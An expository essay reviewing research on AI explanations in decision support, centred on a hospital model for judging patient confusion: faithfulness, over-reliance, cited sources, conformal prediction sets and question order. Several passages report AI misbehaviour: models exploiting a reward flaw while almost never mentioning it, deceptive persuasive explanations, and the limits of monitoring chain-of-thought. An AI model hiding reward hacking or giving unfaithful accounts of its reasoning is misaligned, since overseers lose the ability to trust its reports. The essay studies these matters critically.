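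- *Prediction* means getting the choice right, which one can establish by testing on new cases.
- *Rationale generation* means producing a coherent and plausible account of the choice, which readers can judge.
- *Explanation* means identifying what actually generated or shaped the choice, which requires evidence about that cause.

A system can predict accurately and give a plausible explanation without having used that explanation to make the prediction. Wang describes a language model that predicts which gambles people will accept and attributes their choices to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Its predictions may be accurate and its explanation may sound like good psychology, but a system that predicted the choice first and then wrote an explanation to match could do equally well. Telling the two apart requires a test on which they would differ, such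 as changing what people count as a loss and checking whether their choices shift as loss aversion implies. Passing that test would support the explanation only for that kind of choice in that population.

The language model's explanation of the doctors' decisions would also need a test. If it attributes those decisions to whether patients live alone, the hospital could show doctors pairs of records that differ only in that detail. Even a faithful chain of thought would show only how the language model arrived at its guess about the doctors, and that guess could still be wrong.

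Wang considers several replies. Some researchers value prediction with or without an explanation, and others count any account that helps a user as an explanation. Wang accepts both views as long as nobody presents the predictions or accounts as evidence about causes. A third reply is that people are also unreliable about their own reasons. In experiments where researchers secretly swapped the option a person had chosen, some people gave convincing reasons for a choice they had never made. Wang thinks this supports caution, since psychologists treat what people say about their motives as data to check.

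The same distinction applies to systems that use a language model to put another model's explanation into words. In *DiagnoLLM* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a neural network predicts Alzheimer's disease with 88% accuracy, an attribution method scores its inputs, and a language model turns the scores into reports for doctors and patients. Xu and colleagues had people rate the reports for trust, completeness and suitability for their audience, which mostly measures plausibility. The reports can be no more faithful than the attribution scores, and the language model may add errors.

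### Finding errors with imperfect explanations

Explanations can still help find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages from online newsgroups were about atheism or Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model would probably have failed on text from anywhere else, a problem that couldn't be seen from its test accuracy. LIME's weights didn't have to be exact to help here, because once they led someone to look at the headers, a count of the words confirmed the problem.

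*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, makes a similar case for reading a model's written reasoning. The paper acknowledges that this will miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, and recommends using it alongside other methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at actions and outputs.

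Training may also make the reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its output. This stage improved three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and also helped models without that damage. The paper links the gains to better faithfulness but leaves open whether they would survive further training.

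Incomplete explanations are more useful to a hospital looking for a pattern across many cases than to a clinician judging one. Suppose the hospital's model wrongly uses age to decide that 40 patients are confused, and its explanations mention age in 25% of such cases. An auditor who reads all 40 explanations should find about ten that mention it. If the omissions are independent, the chance of finding none is 0.75⁴⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. The clinician treating the 78-year-old woman reads only one explanation, and there is a 75% chance that it leaves out her age.

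Omissions may not be independent, and models almost never mention some faults. Chen, Benton and colleagues also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, yet in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. If a model mentioned a fault 2% of the time, the auditor would have about a 45% chance of finding no mention of it in all 40 explanations. Changing the patient's age in each record and running the model again would be a better test, because it does not depend on the model's explanations.

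## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

An explanation that leaves out part of what the model did could still be worth showing if it helped a clinician make better decisions. Researchers test this by giving some people a model's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation, and comparing how often each group is right. On average, explanations have made little difference to accuracy, though they have improved decisions in some settings. They often make people more willing to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong.

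### Complementary performance and over-reliance

A person and an AI achieve complementary performance if they are more accurate together than either is alone. If they don't, and only accuracy matters, it would be better to use the more accurate one alone. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) defines over-reliance as failing to correct an AI's wrong recommendations.

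Suppose a clinician judges whether 100 patients are confused. Alone, she would be right about 80 of them, and so would the model. With the model's advice, she might do as follows:

| What she sees | Correct when the model is right (80 patients) | Correct when the model is wrong (20 patients) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 74 | 10 | 84 |
| Advice and an explanation | 77 | 7 | 84 |

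Performance is complementary in both rows. The explanation stops her from rejecting good advice about three patients, but leads her to accept bad advice about three others. She still makes the same number of correct decisions, and she now over-relies on the AI for 13 patients instead of 10.

With a better model, the same change in her behaviour would look like a benefit. If the model were right for 95 patients and she accepted good and bad advice at the same rates as before, the explanation would raise her total from about 90 to 93. But she would get 95 right by always following the model.

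In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier experiments in which people given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone. The team did not beat the AI alone in any of them. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0% and the team 74.6%.

### An AI about as accurate as the participants

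Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative; one task used 50 beer reviews and the other 50 book reviews. The third used 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot tests, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions.

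Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and most of these also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- an explanation of the AI's preferred answer;
- explanations of its two most likely answers;
- an adaptive version, which explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.

For the reviews, LIME chose words to highlight for some participants, and a researcher picked phrases for others. For the law questions, a researcher wrote short arguments based on a preparation book. About 100 people completed each condition. They learned after every answer whether they were right and earned bonuses for high accuracy.

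On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, even without explanations. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone in the main experiment. Adding an explanation of the AI's preferred answer gave 88%, not a significant difference. No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task over showing only the recommendation and confidence.

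The averages don't show that, on the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found it easy to judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, so they may have noticed its mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

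Participants liked the better-written explanations even though these did not improve their decisions. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the researcher's adaptive explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. User approval is therefore poor evidence that an explanation improves decisions.

Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) had reached a similar result in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* The AI's predictions tended to make people more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. Neither experiment involved professionals making decisions in their own field.

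### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest x-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

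Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI. They then assessed six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the x-ray had most influenced the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

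| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Clinicians who had them still did much worse with the biased model than with no model, so the heatmaps were not an adequate safeguard. The study does not rule out that heatmaps help against bias, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

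University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia and lie outside the lungs. Many explanations fail because they misrepresent how the model reached its output, but these heatmaps showed evidence of the fault and the clinicians still made more mistakes. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

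The result matters for the hospital's language model, which might also treat old age as a sign of confusion. However, these clinicians were answering a survey, and each saw only three biased predictions. They might have become suspicious if they had seen the same pattern in 30 patients.

A smaller experiment on brain scans had a similar result with an ordinary model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the increase from adding the heatmap was not significant.

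### Results across many experiments

Meta-analyses combine experiments that used different tasks and scales, so they usually report Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 percentage points.

Two meta-analyses directly compare AI advice with and without explanations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that explanations had an average benefit of 0.07, which was not statistically significant. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) included three times as many articles and found that explanations added a small gain.

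Two other papers mainly examine whether people and AI do better together: *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) and *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), a follow-up on generative AI.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Comparison | Effect (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 11 comparisons, 999 observations | Explained against unexplained advice | 0.07 |
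| Haag | 7,706 participants | Explained against unexplained advice | Small gain |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | Team against people alone | 0.64 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | The same experiments | Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes | Team against people alone | 0.53 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | 171 effect sizes | Team against the better of the two | −0.35 |

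People usually make better decisions with AI advice than without it, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations contribute little to the benefit of AI advice. Even the small gain that Haag found may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger effects. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that score the inputs, give counterfactuals or show similar examples.

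The average effect is near zero, but explanations may still matter in some cases. Schemmer and colleagues calculated from the spread of results that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74.

The two analyses of human-AI teams appear to disagree about explanations. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to team performance. *AutoAnalysis* found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI explained itself. This newer result compares different experiments, which may also have used different tasks or better models, and its authors treat it as a lead for further research. It also measures improvement over people working alone, which could come simply from people accepting a strong model's advice more often. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*,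 and its authors' own checks of that work were small.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn the scores from a method such as SHAP into a readable account. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which people found such accounts more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases. The accounts also helped people understand the reasoning of the model being explained, but did not change how often people agreed with that model.

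Marusich and colleagues then tested whether such text improves decisions. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, gave them predictions that were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, while the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

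Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the model's predictions more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw none, but further analysis suggested that acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as acceptance of right ones. People took longer when the explanations were extremely persuasive and agreed with the model no more often than when they were neutral, perhaps because they found the persuasive explanations unconvincing.

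About 30% of participants beat the model's accuracy when they saw predictions alone or with neutral explanations, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive explanations. The difference was not significant, so it is only weak evidence that persuasive explanations did harm.

These explanations were all written to support the model's actual prediction, not to deceive. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues on beliefs about misinformation, in which deceptive explanations from language models were more persuasive than honest explanations or none. A hospital's model would not normally be set up to deceive anyone, but it can write an equally fluent argument for a wrong answer. If it misread "no longer confused" as confusion, it could still produce a sensible paragraph about the risks of delirium in old age.

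### Why people accept wrong advice

One proposed cause is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which listeners agreed with a person who gave reasons, even when the reasons were wrong. They also cite evidence that people assume a speaker is truthful unless something makes them suspicious. A fluent explanation can therefore increase trust even if no one examines its content. Marusich and colleagues cite a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it explains its answers.

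Checking an explanation also takes effort. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 17% of participants judging reviews described using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, but only 2% of those answering the harder law questions did. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27% of those judging beer reviews and 32% of those judging book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. A clinician who skims a record this way might see a highlighted "confused" and miss the "no longer" in front of it.

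People also need enough expertise to recognise a bad reason. In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams beat either member working alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at the task, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement. This could explain why participants coped with the AI's mistakes on the book reviews, which were easy for them. But the clinicians were experts in medicine and still did badly with the biased model, so they may also have needed some expertise in reading heatmaps.

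These causes are plausible, but the experiments did not isolate them. For example, to separate the effect of trust in fluent language from the effect of the effort needed to check an explanation, researchers would have to vary how hard the explanation is to check while keeping its style the same.

### When explanations have helped

An explanation can help more when it contains information the person doesn't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people tried to detect deceptive text or judge whether a text was positive or negative. All three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deception. In the second task, the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own judgements already reflected, so people had little to gain from them.

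The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what those people lack. In the hospital, highlighting "muddled since yesterday" in a two-line note would tell the clinician nothing new, but in a 40-page record it might lead her to a sentence she would otherwise have missed.

Explanations of how a model works in general may help people decide when to use it. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions in their own field and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, so they delegated more predictions and chose better which ones to delegate.

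Feedback might also make explanations more useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis. Teams fell 0.31 short of their better member when people had explanations but never learned whether their decisions were right. With feedback as well, teams did 0.30 better than that member, though the margin of uncertainty for this figure included zero. Perhaps people need feedback to learn which explanations accompany good advice.

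That conclusion is tentative because none of the experiments varied feedback itself, and only 24 effect sizes came from teams with both explanations and feedback. The paper's 2025 preprint lists Bansal and colleagues' experiment among the studies with feedback, but explanations did not improve accuracy in that experiment. Its teams performed well even without explanations, probably in part because the AI and the participants were equally accurate. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and explanations did not improve accuracy there either. However, Berger and colleagues' result was in the same direction when they controlled for each of the other factors in the meta-analysis, and 20 or 50 cases may be too few for people to learn much.

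Clinicians often get feedback late or not at all. If a patient goes home and recovers, nobody may ever find out whether she was confused on the night she arrived. The hospital could provide faster feedback by having staff give a formal mental test to a sample of patients and report the results to the clinicians who had seen the model's answers.

### Explanations for other purposes

Defenders of explanations can reply that better decisions about individual cases are only one reason to want them. Developers use explanations to find faults, patients may need them to challenge a decision, and some people think anyone affected by a decision deserves to know the reasons for it. Experiments that measure a decision-maker's accuracy do not test whether explanations serve these other purposes.

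Explanations have exposed other faults like the one LIME revealed in the newsgroup classifier. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. If hospitals changed how they arranged such visits, the model's predictions could become dangerously wrong.

For debugging, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends comparing the inputs that contribute most to right and wrong predictions, but warns that the two lists may overlap. Jabbour and colleagues' results are a reason not to leave debugging to clinicians who are treating patients, even though the US Food and Drug Administration had called for transparent models so that clinicians could review the models' reasoning.

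For a patient who wants to challenge a decision, explanations would be useful if they helped people find and correct mistakes about themselves. These experiments provide little evidence on this, because the participants were making decisions about other people or about texts. An explanation that the 78-year-old woman can dispute could be valuable to her even if it never made a clinician more accurate.

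If respect for patients requires giving them reasons, a hospital owes them reasons whether or not anyone decides better as a result. This makes faithfulness more important, since a convincing but false explanation would not give the woman what she is owed. The hospital can explain the decision to her without adding to the clinician's over-reliance by keeping the explanation off the clinician's screen until the decision has been made.

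## What can a decision-maker be shown so that the answer can be checked?

Explanations have done little, on average, to make people's decisions more accurate. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation improves a decision mainly when it lets the person verify the answer, and most explanations do not.

Suppose an AI has to decide whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", a person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If it also draws the route, she can follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall. She doesn't need to know how the AI found the route. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning less important than whether it lets a person verify the answer.

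Suppose a court tool predicts that a defendant will be arrested again, and lists his age and three prior arrests as the main reasons. The judge can confirm both facts in the file, but cannot tell from them whether the defendant will be arrested again. At best, the list shows how the tool reached its forecast.

Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let a decision-maker check the answer. A reader can confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm from a highlighted sentence that says so, if the source is reliable. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects is not enough to tell whether the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

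Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people working with the AI also did better than either alone when they had no explanations. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

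Even a poor AI can help if its answers are easy to check. In one example, a person working alone is right 80% of the time and the AI only 10% of the time, but she can always tell when the AI is right. She accepts those answers and works out the rest herself, so her accuracy is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.80) = 82%.

### Quoted sources

The hospital could put the nurse's words, "muddled since yesterday, per daughter", beside the model's answer, with a link to the page of the record. Ordinary software can confirm that the words appear on that page. The clinician can then compare them with NICE's definition of confusion.

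A language model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a source that seems to fit, so a citation is not a record of where the answer came from. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models cannot currently trace their output back to the original training data. The reader can still check the answer if the cited source supports it, but often the source does not.

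For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of the results. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview included an instruction for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared in none of the cited pages. Among overviews for high-risk questions, 17.6% had no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

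A working link does not show that the cited paper supports the claim. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, checked 4,863 citations from AI agents that answered biomedical research questions. More than 99% led to a real paper, but 15.9% of those did not support the claim. One agent gave a roughly correct figure for a vaccine's effectiveness but cited an eye study that never mentioned vaccines. The 15.9% figure comes from using a language model to judge whether each paper supported the claim. Using a model from a different family gave 10.6%.

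An exact quotation is easier to check than a link to a whole paper. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines, with a word-for-word quotation for every claim. A language model again judged how many claims the quotations fully supported. The last column shows the result after a search for better quotations in the passages the answering model had already read.

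| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported | After a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the stronger models' unsupported claims had partial support. A claim might name a drug, a dose and an age group while the quotation covers only the drug. A reader who saw an accurate quotation and a familiar drug name could easily miss that the dose and age group were unsupported. The last column suggests that selecting better quotations would fix much of the problem without a better model.

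Citation quality also varies among agents that write long research reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Revision can also remove citations entirely, as in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), where 68% of one agent's reports had none left after it reviewed and rewrote them.

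People also cite sources that do not support their statements. *Med-V1* (2026) describes using a model to check about 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines. The model classified 54.2% of the sources as strongly or partly supporting the statement. Reviewers confirmed 32 cases in which the cited article contradicted the guideline. These rates are not directly comparable with those for AI systems, because the studies used different judges and standards.

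An answer can have a correct citation for every sentence and still be poor, for example because it leaves out the most important warning. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported its statements and how accurate the overview was by doctors' marking criteria.

### Calibrated probabilities

When no single passage can settle an answer, it may help to show how likely the model is to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If the hospital takes 200 records for which a calibrated model gave its answer an 80% probability, expert readings should agree with the model in about 160.

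Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that the raw probabilities from modern neural networks usually fail this test. Even a calibrated probability may not be useful. If 30% of patients are confused, a model that gives every patient a 30% chance of confusion is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help anyone identify which patients are confused.

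How a display presents uncertainty can affect behaviour in unexpected ways. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. Some people saw no measure of uncertainty, while others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

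None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, yet less likely to search the web or open the links provided. People seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The displays also differed in visual design, and the word shading used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment cannot fully isolate the effect of detail.

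Lower confidence is not necessarily a benefit. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants were less confident when they were shown a forecast's uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single best answer with a set of possible answers. The set is small when the model is sure and larger when it is not. The user chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the method guarantees that:

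P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

Here x is the case, y is the correct answer and C(x) is the set that the method produces. If α is 0.10, the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time. The hospital could apply the method to the confusion finding as follows:

1. Collect 99 past records that experts have labelled and that played no part in training the model.
2. For each record, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
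3. Put the scores in ascending order and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For each new patient, show every answer with a score below 0.80, which means a probability above 0.20.

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, the clinician sees only "yes". If it gives "yes" 0.70 and "no" 0.30 for the 78-year-old woman, the clinician sees both answers and has a reason to test the patient's mental state personally.

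The guarantee works because a new patient's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of old scores, so there is a 90% chance that it falls below the 90th. This requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. It does not require the model to be good or the data to follow any particular distribution. But if a new records system changes how nurses describe confusion, the old cases may no longer represent the new ones, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

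The guarantee also applies to patients on average, not to each group. If 80% of patients have clear notes and their sets are always right, the sets for the other 20% could be right only half the time and the overall rate would still be 90%. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for cases with large sets, where clinicians most need help.

Sets are more informative when there are more than two possible answers. In an example from *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a model was identifying the subtype of a breast cancer. With a threshold of 0.860, the set contained three subtypes that differed in their status for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. The doctor could see from this that the patient needed another HER2 test before treatment. Across four tasks, the set contained the correct answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's single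 best answer was wrong, although someone still had to pick it from the set.

A prediction set can also mislead by including too many classes. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels several experts gave to the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones.

### Trials of prediction sets

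Cresswell and colleagues tested prediction sets in a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and others saw conformal prediction sets. Both kinds of set included the correct answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were smaller, averaging between 1.68 and 2.49 answers.

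On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed answers. On the emotions task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed answers. Conformal sets seemed to help most when they contained only one answer.

However, the model alone was right 67.2% of the time on that task, and it also beat the assisted people at classifying names. People with sets beat the model only on the photographs, which they saw for less than a quarter of a second. The trial is therefore good evidence that conformal sets are better than fixed lists, but not that a person with a set decides better than the model alone.

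*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), an earlier experiment with 120 people by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, found that showing sets improved performance compared with showing only the top answer. Cresswell and colleagues object that the researchers picked images by hand to highlight the model's mistakes, which breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Babbar and colleagues also found that sets could become too large to be useful, so they had the system leave some cases to the person without showing a set. However, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) suggests that large sets can still help people who have little idea what an image shows.

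### Evidence for and against several options

A prediction set lists the possible answers but gives no evidence for choosing among them. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes evaluative AI, in which the person chooses which possibilities to explore and the system supplies evidence for and against each, without having to recommend one.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that helps a doctor diagnose a skin lesion. The system rules out unlikely conditions and shows the doctor several plausible ones instead of a single diagnosis. These might include melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, each listed with the signs that support and contradict it.

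Fok and Weld use a maze to show why alternatives matter. Suppose a maze has three exits and an AI recommends one as the closest. Drawing the route to that exit does not help a person check the answer much, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, because the person could compare them, but they did not test this.

One way to measure evidence is the weight of evidence, which compares how likely an observation is if a hypothesis is true and if it is false:

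weight = log( P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not hypothesis) )

If nurses write "muddled" in the notes of 30% of confused patients and 3% of others, the word is ten times as likely when the patient is confused, so it counts strongly for confusion. If they write "chatting to staff" in the notes of 10% of confused patients and 40% of others, that phrase counts against confusion. A screen could show both phrases with their weights.

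Experiments on evaluative AI have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people were more accurate and less likely to accept wrong advice with a display based on weights of evidence than with a recommendation and an explanation. They also rejected good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement in decisions, and participants made little use of the evidence. They saw evidence only when they asked for it, which may be one reason for the difference. A clinician in a hurry may not ask for evidence against the answer she already favours.

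### Judgement before advice

The hospital could instead show the clinician the model's answer only after she has recorded whether she thinks the patient is confused. People who see advice first may anchor on it, adjusting their view too little from that starting point. Her record also shows where she and the model disagree, and those cases deserve another look.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors made a diagnosis and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. Individual doctors corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses, but they also abandoned some correct diagnoses for wrong advice. The procedure helps only if doctors correct more diagnoses than they spoil. Suppose a doctor initially gets 80 of 100 cases right. If she then corrects 40% of her 20 errors but abandons 10% of her 80 correct diagnoses, she gains eight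 cases and loses eight, so her accuracy stays at 80%.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. They had learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by following it.

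People who were more confident at the start were less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching by about 42%. That helps if confident people are usually right, but it also makes them less likely to correct their mistakes.

The order also matters for the model. As its title suggests, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns what happens when the AI sees the clinician's view. In one of its designs, the AI pauses and lets the clinician paste in her own assessment. If she does not, it analyses the case independently and then prompts her for her reasoning. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore record the clinician's judgement without passing it to the model.

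### Conversation with the model

The other displays fix in advance what the clinician can see. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which clinicians can ask questions about a prediction and a language model answers them using a library of medical texts. The paper reports only preliminary experiments on a public set of diabetes records.

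Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) go further in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, proposing that a language model act like a good teacher. Over several exchanges, the model would work out what the user knows and misunderstands and adapt its explanations, while the user builds a more accurate picture of the model. Suppose a clinician assumes that the hospital's model counts a patient as confused only after a formal mental test. The model could infer this from her questions and tell her, without being asked, that it also accepts informal remarks from relatives.

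A model's account of itself can be unfaithful, so the clinician should not simply believe this. She can check it by running the model on a record that contains such a remark but no formal test. The hospital could also have clinicians predict the model's answers on new records before and after a conversation with it. If their predictions did not become more accurate, the conversation did not improve their understanding of the model.

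Kim and colleagues' paper is a proposal with hypothetical examples and reports no experiment. They acknowledge that the method is hard to evaluate because the person's replies are part of it, so no two conversations are the same. They also warn that a conversation may miss important behaviour if the model is deceptive, and that methods which inspect a model's internals may suit high-stakes, safety-critical uses better. Researchers might reduce this risk by questioning a model while they alter its internal parts, then comparing its account with the effects of the changes.

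### Clinicians and checkable displays in 2026

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare shows how a patient's predicted risk has changed over time and lists the factors that contributed most. Clinicians can click on a date to see the underlying measurements, and a language model adds a written recommendation. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five from an ordinary summary of the record.

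The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of them. These clinicians were right 72.5% of the time with AICare and 62.5% without it, or 29 and 25 decisions out of 40, a difference that could easily be chance. The results also varied with experience:

| Clinicians | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Five senior | 56.0% | 80.0% |
| Three junior | 73.3% | 60.0% |

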